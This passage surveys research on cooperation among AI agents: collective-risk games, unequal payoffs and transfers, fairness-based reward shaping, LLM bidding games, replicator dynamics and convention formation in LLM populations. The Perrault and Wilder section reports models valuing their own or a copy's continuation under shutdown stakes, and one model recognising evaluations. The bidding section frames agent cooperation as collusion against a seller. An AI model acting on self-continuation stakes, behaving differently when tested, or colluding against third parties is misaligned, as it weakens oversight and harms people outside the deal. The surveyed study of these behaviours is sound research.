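*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of stating a goal. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a known probability r. If everyone contributes an equal share of the target, each player keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − r, so the group should contribute only if r is above 50%. When r is zero, contributors lose units and help nobody.

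The researchers ran 3,950 games with five models. In 1,450 of them, copies of one model played together. The table shows how much each copy contributed on average over the ten rounds of these games. For the last three columns, the prompts told the model to care only about its own final cash.

| Model | No goal, zero risk | Own cash, zero risk | Own cash, 10% risk | Own cash, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
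| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Without a stated goal, four of the five models contributed even when the risk of disaster was zero. Removing words such as "climate account" and "disaster" from the prompt hardly changed this for most of them, but stating the selfish goal did. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a small contribution at 10% risk to the equal share at 90%. Three of the models could usually say which choice paid better at a given risk, but their contributions barely changed with the risk. Strong risk aversion might explain contributing at 10% risk, but not at zero risk.

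Without a stated goal, Qwen3-235B's groups reached the target in only 2% of games. Each member typically contributed 2 units per round for nine rounds and nothing in the last. Unlike in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player here can lose by defecting in the last round. If the other five contribute their full shares, a player that skips its last contribution saves 2 units but puts its remaining 22 at risk. At a 90% risk of losing them, it keeps 2.2 units on average, instead of the 20 it would have kept by contributing. Five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target with a sixth copy, but in only 11 of 30 games when a Qwen3-235B agent replaced that copy.

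The models also adapted poorly to partners with fixed behaviour. When the other five always contributed nothing, the target was out of reach, and when they always contributed 4, they reached it without help. An agent should contribute nothing in either case, but no model consistently did. Some early contributions may have been attempts to learn what the partners would do, but that can't explain why Grok 4.20 gave another 16 units per game after generous partners had reached the target. It may have miscounted, because the prompt didn't show the running total.

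Claude Haiku 4.5 took part in three of these experiments, and its results depended heavily on the setting. It almost always defected in Kundu and colleagues' single-round game, where the prompt included an instruction to maximise its points and no reference to similarity. It cooperated about 39% of the time in Affonso's repeated games. In the collective-risk game, when the risk was zero, adding one sentence about its own cash cut its contribution from about half of its units to almost nothing.

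### Finding out why an agent cooperates

An agent may also cooperate because it values its partner's payoff. If it values each of its partner's points at w times one of its own, cooperating in the bug-report game has a net value of 3w − 1, which is positive when w is above 1/3. The same action can therefore come from hope of a future reward, from expecting the partner to make the same choice, or from concern for the partner.

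In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They told GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 that they had to earn credits to pay for their own computing, and that an instance whose balance fell below zero would shut down permanently. Each model chose between packages that gave different amounts of credits or different tasks to itself and another model. The description of the other model ranged from the choosing model's own "continuation" to a model with different weights and history.

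In the basic version, the other model would not learn about the choice and so could not reward it. GPT-5.6 Sol still valued a credit for its continuation as highly as one for itself. It was often willing to shut down so that its continuation could receive 10,000 extra credits, but almost never for a "fork", even though the two descriptions were otherwise identical. Perrault and Wilder take this as evidence of concern for the other model that depends on how close that model seems. GPT-5.6 Sol gave more credits away when the prompt said that future partners would see its choices, so reputation mattered too. GLM 5.3 behaved similarly.

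Claude Fable 5.1 valued credits for nearly every other model as highly as its own and was willing to shut down to keep the other model running. Making its choices public had little effect. It was less generous mainly towards a model that spent its spare credits on video games, and it was more willing to let that model shut down.

A third version tested whether similarity between models affected cooperation. The prompt said that this was an evaluation, repeated many times, and that success meant a high average number of credits per model. Copies that could count on each other would then do well by cooperating. But GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became less cooperative, while Claude Fable 5.1 began to favour its continuation and fork over other models. In Kundu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, most models cooperated with similar partners. Their prompt stated the similarity as a number and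 drew attention to it, whereas here the models had to work out why similarity might matter.

Perrault and Wilder warn that changes in framing can greatly alter these models' behaviour, so the results may not carry over to other settings. The models may also have behaved differently because they were being tested. GLM 5.3 referred to a test or simulation in 19% of its answers in the basic version and in 46% when the prompt called the situation an evaluation.

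## Cooperating against self-interest with unequal payoffs

In the bug-report game, the two agents share one threshold for cooperation because their payoffs are the same. Suppose instead that B's bugs are harder to describe, so B loses 2 points by writing a report, while A still loses 1. The agent that receives a report still gains 3 points.

| | B: cooperate | B: defect |
|---|---|---|
| A: cooperate | 2, 1 | −1, 3 |
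| A: defect | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

Each agent still earns more by defecting in a single round. If the game repeats, A's threshold for δ, cost divided by benefit, is now 1/3, and B's is 2/3. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if both agents meet their thresholds. At δ = 1/2, A would cooperate with a partner that did the same, but B would defect. A expects this and defects too, so both earn 0 instead of 2 for A and 1 for B.

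If the agents also have different discount factors, whether cooperation can last may depend on which agent is less patient. Suppose one agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.4. Cooperation can last if A is the less patient agent, because 0.4 is above the 1/3 that A needs, but not if B is.

### Paying the agent with the higher cost

If the agents can give each other points, for example as computing credits, A can make a transfer, a payment to B that depends on what B does. Suppose A pays B 0.5 in every round in which both cooperate. Each then earns 1.5 per round, and cooperating is at least as good as taking 3 once if 1.5/(1 − δ) ≥ 3. The threshold is now 1/2 for both agents, so they can cooperate at δ = 1/2, which they couldn't do before.

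A transfer of t changes A's threshold to (1 + t)/3 and B's to (2 − t)/3. The thresholds always add up to 1, so a transfer can lower one only by raising the other, and can't bring both below 1/2. At δ = 1/2, only a transfer of exactly 0.5 works. At δ = 0.6, any transfer from 0.2 to 0.8 works, so the agents can disagree about its size. A transfer of 0.2 leaves A with 1.8 and B with 1.2, while a transfer of 0.8 leaves A with 1.2 and B with 1.8. As in Battle of the Sexes, both agents want an agreement but prefer different ones.

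B's threshold also depends on when A pays. If A paid at the start of the round, B could take the 0.5 and defect, earning 3.5, and B's threshold would rise to 4/7. Paying afterwards avoids this, but then B needs some assurance that A will pay.

Agents that can't make payments can adjust how much each of them does. Suppose B writes up only a fraction f of its bugs, which lowers its own payoff by 2f and raises A's by 3f. A's threshold becomes 1/(3f) and B's becomes 2f/3. When f is about 0.71, both thresholds are 0.47, slightly lower than with the transfer. But the joint payoff falls from 3 to 2.71, because B no longer reports some bugs worth reporting.

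### Unequal endowments and productivities

Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, studied this problem in a public goods game whose players differ in two ways. In each round, player i receives an endowment eᵢ and contributes a fraction xᵢ of it to a common pool. Each contribution grows by a factor rᵢ, the player's productivity, and all n players share the pool equally. Player i's payoff is

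uᵢ = (r₁e₁x₁ + … + rₙeₙxₙ)/n + (1 − xᵢ)eᵢ.

Every productivity lies between 1 and n, which makes the game a social dilemma. Here δ is the probability of another round.

Hauser and colleagues prove that players can sustain full contributions exactly when it is an equilibrium for everyone to contribute everything until someone defects, and nothing from then on. With two players, the condition for player 1 is

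δ ≥ (2 − r₁)e₁/(r₂e₂),

and player 2's condition swaps the numbers. This is again cost divided by benefit. The formula shows why a lopsided division of endowments is harmful. If player 1 has most of the tokens, it saves a lot by defecting, and player 2 has little to withhold in return. When one player has nearly everything, its threshold exceeds 1 and full cooperation is impossible at any δ.

To test the theory, the researchers recruited 436 people online and paired them for at least 20 rounds. From round 20 on, each round had a 50% chance of being followed by another. Each player knew the other's endowment and productivity. The table gives results for the 203 pairs that finished, with player 1's numbers before player 2's. The thresholds follow from the formula above, and the surplus is the pair's payoffs minus their endowments.

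| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Thresholds for δ | Share contributed | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.25, 0.25 | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| Unequal endowments | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.75, 0.08 | 49.0% | 29.4% |
| Unequal productivities | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.08, 0.37 | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| Aligned inequality | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.23, 0.12 | 73.5% | 55.1% |
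| Misaligned inequality | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.03, 1.11 | 45.5% | 23.1% |

Contributions were lowest in the two treatments where one player had a high threshold. With misaligned inequality, the less productive player had three quarters of the tokens and a threshold above 1, so full cooperation was not an equilibrium however long the game lasted. These players contributed 39.7% of their endowment, compared with 62.9% for their poorer but more productive partners. In 12.4% of rounds, each player gave exactly 25 tokens, which was everything the poorer player had but only a third of what the richer one had.

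With aligned inequality, where the more productive player had the larger endowment, the two players contributed almost identical shares of their endowments (73.4% and 73.8%). The poorer player earned 70.8 tokens per round from an endowment of 25, only slightly less than the 72.2 that the less productive player earned from an endowment of 50 in the treatment with equal endowments.

Unequal endowments cut contributions by about a third, even though the threshold was only 0.75 and the next round was certain for the first 19 rounds. One likely reason is that the thresholds assume permanent punishment and no mistakes. If players sometimes defect by accident, permanent punishment soon ends all cooperation. In the researchers' simulations, which included such errors, cooperation depended on a strategy called win-stay lose-shift. Players using it contribute everything if both players gave the same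 fraction of their endowments in the previous round and nothing otherwise, so a pair can recover from a mistake. This strategy was an equilibrium in the three treatments with high contributions, but not in the other two.

The experiment doesn't show that inequality is good for cooperation in general. If the players differ only in their endowments, an equal division is always best in this game. If their productivities differ, the threshold that both players can meet is lowest when

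e₁/e₂ = √[r₂(2 − r₂)/(r₁(2 − r₁))].

For productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, this gives the more productive player 69% of the tokens and gives both players a threshold of 0.17. As with the unreported bugs, changing the division raises one threshold and lowers the other by the same factor, so the best division makes the two thresholds equal.

A different division produces the most. *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas* (Hübner, Staab and colleagues, 2024) derives the division that maximises the total payoff while keeping full cooperation an equilibrium. If δ is 0.5, this division gives the more productive player 87% of the tokens, and the pair would make 182 from every 100 tokens, compared with 171 at the 69% division and 160 at an equal one. But the more productive player's threshold would be exactly 0.5, so cooperation would break down if δ fell at all. In the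 paper's simulations, players earned most near the payoff-maximising division when conditions favoured cooperation, and did better with a more equal one when mistakes and noise made cooperation fragile.

Hübner and colleagues also show that the most robust division becomes more equal as groups grow. The largest endowment should be at most (n − 1)/(n − r) times the smallest, where r is the highest productivity. In a group of ten where the highest productivity is 2, the largest endowment should be at most 12.5% larger than the smallest. Each member of a larger group receives a smaller share of what its own contribution produces, so differences in productivity have less effect on how much a member loses by contributing.

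An operator who divides a computing budget among agents faces a similar choice. The model supports giving more to the agents whose work helps the others most, but only by a margin the operator can justify, because too much inequality always prevents cooperation and productivities are hard to measure. It is less certain that language models would behave like the people in the experiment. Aligned inequality worked well only because richer players matched the share their partner contributed, rather than the number of tokens, and an agent with a different idea of fairness might not do that.

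### Learning agents that compare rewards

Researchers who train agents by reinforcement learning have tried to build a concern for fairness into the rewards. One method, inequity aversion, subtracts a penalty when an agent's recent rewards differ from those of the others. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, write the adjusted reward as

r̂ᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(sⱼ − sᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(sᵢ − sⱼ, 0),

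where rᵢ is agent i's reward from the environment, N is the number of agents, and the sums run over all the other agents j. The quantity s is a running total of an agent's rewards in which older ones count for less. The weight α sets the penalty for falling behind, and β sets the penalty for getting ahead.

When the agents are identical, a gap in rewards usually means that one has defected, and the penalties discourage this. When their payoffs differ, a gap can appear even when both cooperate. In the game with costs of 1 and 2, mutual cooperation gives A 2 and B 1. If we leave out the running totals, B's adjusted reward is 1 − α. With α = 1, B is no better off than under mutual defection, and with a larger α it is worse off. B can also shrink its penalty by lowering A's reward, which gives it a reason to harm a partner that has cooperated.

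Comparing raw payoffs can even make a defector look like the victim. Demir and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players face prison terms, and one player's earlier conviction adds five years to any sentence that player receives. If that player defects against a cooperator, the defector gets five years and the cooperator gets three. The raw numbers imply that the cooperator should feel guilty, because the defector is worse off.

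Their correction measures each agent's rewards against its own range:

ŝᵢ = (sᵢ − sᵢ,min)/(sᵢ,max − sᵢ,min),

where the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values of s that agent i has had so far. In the prison example, both players score 0.67 for mutual cooperation, and a defector scores 1 against a cooperator's 0. The correction works perfectly here because the conviction adds the same amount to every outcome. In the game with costs of 1 and 2, A's payoffs run from −1 to 3 and B's from −2 to 3, so mutual cooperation scores 0.75 for A and 0.6 for B. The gap falls from 1 to 0.15 but doesn't disappear.

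The range is flawed because it is based on the rewards an agent has experienced rather than those it could have achieved. An agent that others have exploited from the start has seen only low rewards, so when it reaches the top of that narrow range, it scores 1, as though it were doing as well as possible.

Demir and colleagues made two further changes. Agents with more influence on the environment can have larger penalties, and agents no longer need constant access to everyone's rewards. Each agent learns the rewards of the agents it can see, and those agents pass on their latest estimates of the others' rewards. The researchers applied the same changes to social value orientation, a related method that penalises an agent when the ratio of the others' average reward to its own differs from a target. They set up two environments with unequal rewards.

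In Coins, a red and a blue agent collect coins of both colours. Each agent benefits from any coin it picks up, but taking a coin of its partner's colour hurts the partner. In the unequal version, one agent earned 0.5 per coin and the other 1.5. The high-reward agent lost 3 whenever its partner took one of its coins, while the low-reward agent lost 1. Agents with no concern for fairness took every coin they could and ended with an average return of about zero. Ordinary inequity aversion produced some cooperation, but the high-reward agent in particular continued to take its partner's coins. With the corrected version of inequity aversion, both agents learned faster and collected only their own coins.

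In Harvest, ten agents gather apples, which grow back only if enough apples remain nearby. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps. Five agents earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. The two standard methods failed here in different ways:

- With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents fell behind, received heavy penalties and eventually stopped moving. The high-reward agents collected the remaining apples.
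- With social value orientation, both kinds of agent fired equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low-reward agents were aiming at them, since removing a high earner narrows the gap.

The corrected versions removed both problems. Under inequity aversion, all ten agents now took part and fired less, and under social value orientation, the high-reward agents no longer spent more time out of the game. The corrections also helped when the agents had equal rewards but unequal abilities, such as when some had a wider beam. These comparisons changed the reward scale and the source of information together, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the scale alone.

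Another approach has learning agents compensate each other. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) found that inequity aversion failed to produce cooperation in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, with either the original or rescaled payoffs. In their own method, agents exchange the difference between one agent's latest reward and the other's average. If one agent earns 3 by defecting and its partner is averaging −1, the defector gives the partner 4 points. This leaves the defector with −1 and the partner with 3, so the defector no longer benefits from defecting.

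Altmann and colleagues designed this method to withstand changes in payoffs, but they analyse only changes that affect all agents alike, and the method still compares raw rewards. In the game with costs of 1 and 2, once the agents' averages have settled at 2 and 1, any exchange during mutual cooperation would move at least 1 point per round from A to B. That is twice the transfer that equalises their thresholds, and B would end up with the larger share.

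### Language models with equal and unequal valuations

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* tests language models in two games where self-interest lowers everyone's payoff. In the allocation game, agents bid for a fixed resource, and each pays its bid and receives a share proportional to it. In the quantity game, each agent chooses how much to buy at a price equal to the total that all agents buy, so each purchase raises the price for everyone.

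The paper cites earlier results by Ramesh Johari and John Tsitsiklis showing that selfish play can waste up to a quarter of the possible value in the allocation game and about a third in severe cases of the quantity game. These bounds treat payments as transfers rather than losses, so the agents can fall much further short of their best joint payoff. Suppose two agents each value the whole resource at 2. In equilibrium, both bid 0.5, receive half the resource and keep 0.5 after paying. If both bid 0.1, they still receive half each but keep 0.9. The resource produces the same value in both cases, so the agents' gain comes entirely from the seller, whose income falls from 1 to 0.2 and who would see their cooperation as collusion.

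The agents ran on Gemini Pro in separate sessions and didn't know each other's valuations. When prompted to maximise their payoff in the current round only, they moved to the Nash equilibrium. When prompted to maximise their total over all rounds, they changed their bids or quantities slowly, and the result depended on where they had started. The cooperative results came from a prompt with more guidance. In the allocation game, agents were told that everyone would gain if all bids fell by the same factor, and were advised to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish exploitation. Agents with this prompt approached the best joint payoff. In one run, an agent that had bid 0.1 against its partner's 0.2 kept its bid low because its profit had still risen from 0.50 to 0.57.

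So the experiment shows that these agents could carry out a cooperative plan, but not that they would have thought of it themselves. The paper prints the cooperative advice only for the allocation game, so it is unclear how strongly the prompt for the quantity game encouraged cooperation.

In the quantity game, an agent that values each unit at b and buys x units has a payoff of x(b − X), where X is the total bought. With two agents and b = 15 for both, each buys 5 in equilibrium and earns 25. Their combined payoff is highest when each buys 3.75 and earns 28.1. Both models started by buying 5.0. One cut its purchase to 4.0 in round 2 and to 3.75 in round 3, when the other cut to 4.0. By round 5, both bought 3.75. An agent could then have earned 31.6 in a single round by buying 5.625. If its partner would respond by returning to the equilibrium for good, the agent does better by continuing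 to buy 3.75 only if its discount factor δ is at least 0.53.

The agents punished defection but forgave it. When the researchers forced one agent to buy 5.625, the other raised its purchase to 5.0, then returned to 3.75 after the first dropped to 2.5. Cooperation faded near the end. One agent rose to 4.5 in round 9, and in the final round an agent bought 5.25, which is the best response to 4.5. In larger groups, agents cooperated only if they could see what each of the others had bought. Knowing just the total wasn't enough, because although it's all an agent needs to calculate its own payoff, it doesn't reveal who has defected.

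The researchers then gave the two agents different valuations. While the gap was small, the agents continued to buy similar quantities. Once it was large, they switched abruptly to self-interested play. The paper doesn't state the gap at which this happened or how many runs the result is based on.

The payoffs suggest why unequal valuations make cooperation so difficult. Suppose agent 1 values each unit at 16 and agent 2 at 14. In equilibrium they buy 6 and 4 units at a price of 10, and earn 36 and 16. The joint payoff is highest when agent 1 buys alone, because it values every unit more. It would buy 8 units and earn 8 × (16 − 8) = 64. Agent 2 would earn nothing, so it would have no reason to give up its 16.

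Buying equal quantities doesn't solve the problem either. If both agents buy q, agent 1 earns q(16 − 2q), which is at most 32, whereas it earns 36 in the equilibrium. When the valuations average 15, agent 1 is better off in the equilibrium than at any equal quantity once the gap between them exceeds about 0.9. Agents that cooperate by buying equal quantities would therefore have a reason to stop suddenly as the gap grows, but the paper reports too few figures to check whether the models switched at that point.

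| Arrangement | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (6 and 4 units) | 36 | 16 | 52 |
| Equal quantities (4 each) | 32 | 24 | 56 |
| Both cut by a fifth (4.8 and 3.2) | 38.4 | 19.2 | 57.6 |
| Agent 1 buys alone in 3 rounds of 5, agent 2 in the other 2 | 38.4 | 19.6 | 58 |
| Agent 1 always buys alone and pays agent 2 22 | 42 | 22 | 64 |

Three of the arrangements leave both agents better off than the equilibrium. If they cut their purchases by the same proportion rather than to the same amount, both gain without any payment. This resembles the difference between matching shares and matching tokens in Hauser and colleagues' experiment. Taking turns does slightly better. Only a transfer lets them reach the full 64. The transfer must be at least 16 to compensate agent 2 and at most 28 to be worthwhile for agent 1.

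The transfer also gives agent 1 a reason to cheat. After agent 2 has stayed out of the market, agent 1 can keep the 22 and earn 64 once, before play returns to the equilibrium. Agent 1 does at least as well by paying only if its δ is at least 22/28, or about 0.79. A smaller payment is easier to sustain. At the minimum payment of 16, the threshold drops to 0.57, but agent 1 then receives all of the gain.

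Agents that don't know each other's valuations would struggle to find any of these arrangements. According to the paper, the models tended to assume their partner's valuation matched their own. If agent 2 makes this mistake, it will expect an equilibrium in which both buy about 4.7 units. When agent 1 buys 6, agent 2 will mistake this equilibrium choice for greed and may punish it.

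## How strategies spread through a population of agents

In a large population, a strategy can gain ground without any agent reasoning about its partners. Developers may retrain their agents on whatever behaviour has earned the most, users may switch to agents that get better results, and agents may copy what has worked for others. Replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology, represents all three the same way. A strategy's share of the population grows if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less.

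### The replicator equation

Suppose a share x of the agents use strategy 1, the rest use strategy 2, and agents meet at random. The strategies earn f₁ and f₂ on average, and both payoffs usually depend on x. The population average is xf₁ + (1 − x)f₂. Strategy 1 spreads in proportion to its current share and its lead over that average:

dx/dt = x(f₁ − [xf₁ + (1 − x)f₂]) = x(1 − x)(f₁ − f₂).

The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when nearly all agents use the same strategy, because there are either few agents to copy or few left to switch. Change stops when all agents use one strategy or when both strategies earn the same payoff. A strategy that no agent uses stays unused, so new strategies have to come from outside the model, for example from an agent that experiments.

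A strategy that spreads doesn't necessarily make the population better off. In the bug-report game with equal costs, defectors always earn 1 more than cooperators, so the cooperators' share shrinks from any starting point below 100%. The average payoff is twice the cooperators' share, so in a population that starts with 99% cooperators, it falls from 1.98 to almost 0.

### How the starting mix decides

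In a coordination game, agents earn more from a strategy as it becomes more popular. Suppose agents exchange data in one of two formats. Two agents earn 3 each if both use the first format, 2 each if both use the second, and nothing if their formats differ. If a share x of agents uses the first format, they earn 3x on average and the rest earn 2(1 − x), so the first format spreads only if x is above 2/5. If x starts at 45%, users of the first format earn 1.35 on average and the rest earn 1.10, so the first format takes over. If x starts at 35%, the averages are 1.05 and 1.30, so the first format disappears, although every agent would earn more if all used it.

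The better convention wins from most starting mixes here, but not in the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4 and 3. In that game, stag spreads only if more than 75% of the population already plays it, and a single hunter must likewise be more than 75% confident that the other will hunt stag. In general, the risk-dominant equilibrium of a symmetric two-by-two game wins from the wider range of starting mixes.

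### One population or two

In the left/right version of anti-coordination, two agents each earn 1 if they choose differently. The outcome in a population depends on whether agents have roles. Without roles, in a single population where a share x chooses left, left earns 1 − x on average and right earns x. The rarer choice earns more and spreads, so the population settles at half left and half right. Two agents then choose differently half the time, for an average payoff of 1/2.

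Now divide the agents into writers and reviewers, and let each agent meet only agents in the other role. If x is the share of writers who choose left and y is the share of reviewers who do, the equations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x).

Half and half is still an equilibrium, but it is unstable. Suppose 51% of writers and 49% of reviewers choose left. A writer earns 0.51 on average by choosing left and 0.49 by choosing right, so more writers choose left. For reviewers the payoffs are reversed, so more of them choose right. Each shift strengthens the other, until all writers choose left, all reviewers choose right, and everyone earns 1. This is the population version of symmetry breaking between individual agents. The two populations end at half and half only if they start with exactly the same mix.

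Reinhard Selten proved a general version of this result in 1980. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, any small group of newcomers with a different strategy earns less and dies out. Selten showed that when the two agents in a contest always have different roles, an evolutionarily stable strategy never randomises.

To see why, suppose everyone randomises between left and right as a writer. The two options must earn the same, or agents would gain by dropping the worse one. A newcomer that always chooses left as a writer, and otherwise behaves like everyone else, therefore does as well as the others against ordinary agents. It also does as well against other newcomers, because when it is the writer its partner is a reviewer, and newcomers behave normally as reviewers, so nothing drives the newcomers out. Without roles, newcomers that always choose left do badly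 when they meet each other, which keeps the mix at half and half.

Roles can change how agents behave even when they don't change the game's payoffs. In Chicken, a single population without roles settles at the mixed equilibrium, with an average payoff of −0.1. If agents can see which of them claimed a job first, the rule that the first claimant holds firm and the other yields is stable and raises the average to 0. The opposite rule is equally stable, so Selten's theorem doesn't determine which role gets the better payoff.

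### Splitting an asymmetric game into two symmetric ones

Two linked populations are harder to analyse than one because each population's payoffs depend on the other's mix of strategies. With three actions in each role, an analyst has to track four independent shares, too many for a simple diagram. In *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games*, Karl Tuyls and colleagues show how to find the equilibria by analysing two simpler symmetric games, each played within a single population. One uses player A's payoff table and the other uses player B's.

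In the coding game, A's table has the same payoffs as the data-format game, so it balances when 2/5 of agents choose the first option. B's payoffs are 2 and 3, so B's table balances at 3/5. By the theorem, A's table gives B's strategy in the mixed equilibrium, because B's mix makes A indifferent, and B's table gives A's. A therefore chooses the first option with probability 3/5, and B with probability 2/5. The two pure equilibria also appear in both tables.

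The theorem covers only equilibria in which both players use the same set of actions. In the game of left and right, the pure equilibria pair different actions, so neither table shows them. They appear once the names of one player's actions are swapped, which turns the game into pure coordination. Except in some degenerate games, an analyst can find every equilibrium by repeating the check for each possible relabelling of one player's actions. This takes six checks with three actions and more than 3.6 million with ten.

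The method is less informative about where a population will end up. A strict pure equilibrium, where any player would lose by switching, is stable in the original game exactly when it is strict in both simpler games. Mixed equilibria don't carry over in this way. For example, an even split between left and right is stable in a single population but not in two populations with different roles.

### How language models settle on a name

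Language models can also develop conventions by adapting to what their recent partners did, without copying or replacing one another. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this with the naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). They repeatedly drew two agents at random from a population of 24 copies of one model. Each of the two chose one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw its own last five interactions. The prompt described a game with one partner and didn't mention a population.

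Every population agreed on a single letter. Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by round 15, and the older Llama 2 70B took longer. Populations of Llama 3 also agreed when there were 200 agents or 26 letters.

The letters should have been equally likely to win, but some won far more often than others. The clearest test used only two letters, Q and M. Agents with no memory chose each about half the time, yet M won most of the 40 runs with every model. The researchers traced the bias in Llama 3.1 to the agents' first few interactions. After a match, an agent nearly always repeated its letter, and after a mismatch it nearly always switched. These habits favoured neither letter, but choices after two mismatches in a row favoured M. An agent that had played M and then Q chose M next 85% of the time, while one that had played Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time. By the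 third interaction, agents chose M 56% of the time overall, and later interactions reinforced its lead. Testing a single agent with an empty memory would not have revealed this bias.

### How many agents can overturn a convention

The researchers then started each population in full agreement on one letter and added committed agents that always used the other. The table shows the smallest share of committed agents that converted the rest.

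| Model | Runs won by M | Share needed to overturn M | Share needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 36 of 40 | 67% | 46% |
| Llama 3 70B | 40 of 40 | 13% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 of 40 | 42% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 21% | 21% |

A convention that wins more easily is harder to overturn. Llama 3.1 populations that started on Q abandoned it without any committed agents. Claude's split of 26 to 14 is consistent with no bias, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The thresholds are approximate because each comes from ten runs, or only three for Llama 3.

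For comparison, an experiment with people found a threshold of 25%, and theoretical models give 10 to 40%. Replicator dynamics would give 50% here, because the new letter earns more than the old one only when more than half of all partners use it. Short memories help explain how smaller groups can succeed. Suppose each ordinary agent uses whichever letter most of its last five partners used, and 20% of a large population is committed to the new one. By chance, about 6% of ordinary agents will have had at least three partners out of five who used the new letter. These agents switch to it, which raises its share of the whole population to about 25%. At that level, about 10% of ordinary agents find that most of their last five partners used it, and this continues until everyone has switched. In this simple model, any committed group above about 17% is enough.

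### Did the models already know the answer?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise two objections. The first is that the simulation code narrows an agent's options to the last matched word, which makes later matches on that word more likely. The second is that the models may have been trained on descriptions of such games and be repeating the known result. Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked what the setup resembled. Most models identified it as a coordination game and answered that repeating a successful choice was best. Many also predicted convergence.

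In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that the narrowing rule is a standard part of the naming game, and that agreement between two agents doesn't explain agreement across a population. When asked whether they faced one player or many, the models always answered one. An agent that believed this and always repeated its first success would make general agreement harder, because different pairs would settle on different names. The researchers add that knowing the game doesn't let an agent predict which name will win, and can't explain why a committed minority succeeds.

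The reply is strongest on the bias and the tipping points, which vary by model in ways that no textbook result predicts. The convergence is less surprising, since an agent that knows to repeat what worked needs little else to converge. But the narrowing rule can't fully explain it. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated populations of agents whose memory was simply a record of their last five interactions, and these almost always agreed too.

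### Larger and more connected populations

Flint and colleagues made large simulations practical by recording how likely a model was to choose each of two words for every possible memory. With five remembered interactions, there are only 1,365 memories to check. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B on eleven pairs of words. Interaction sometimes strengthened an individual agent's preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where there had been none. Given "her" and "his", populations of Phi-4 and QwQ-32B favoured "her" while populations of the other two favoured "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same leanings.

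Chance matters less as populations grow. In small populations, a few lucky early matches can decide which word wins. Above a certain size, the same word wins every time, provided the population reaches agreement. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For most pairs of words, either both conventions were stable or only the favoured one was. When both are stable, the starting mix determines which one wins, as in the data-format game. These populations always started the same way, with empty memories. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) likewise finds that the boundary between chance and systematic bias depends on population size, how much agents communicate and how strongly they adapt.

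In these simulations any agent could meet any other, but real agents often have fixed contacts. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed the same recorded agents on networks. In a network of 10,000 agents with a few highly connected hubs, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% when they were placed at the hubs, 16% when placed at random and 35% when placed among the least connected agents. The hubs had about 55 contacts each, compared with about 4 for the least connected half, so a committed agent at a hub took part in roughly 13 times as many interactions as one in that half. For most models, conventions were also easier to overturn on networks than in populations where any agent could meet any other, so the earlier thresholds may overstate how secure a convention is.

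### Populations of different models

Each of these populations consisted of copies of one model. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed three models from the same family, with eight agents of each. Each agent's memory started with only its own model's label, a meaningless five-letter string. The prompt didn't mention a reward or a goal of agreeing. In all seven families tested, including GPT-5, Claude 5 and Gemma 4, the strongest model's label won most often. There was no clear winner when the three models were similar in size but came from different families.

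Minegishi and colleagues describe the changing shares with a replicator equation in which a label's "payoff" is its current share multiplied by a weight. The weight measures how strongly a model exaggerates the majority in its memory. It was 3.44 for the largest Gemma 4 model and 2.52 for the smallest. These weights correspond to the 3 and 2 in the data-format game. If only these two models' labels were in use, the larger model's label would tend to win if its starting share were above 42%, even though neither label is better.

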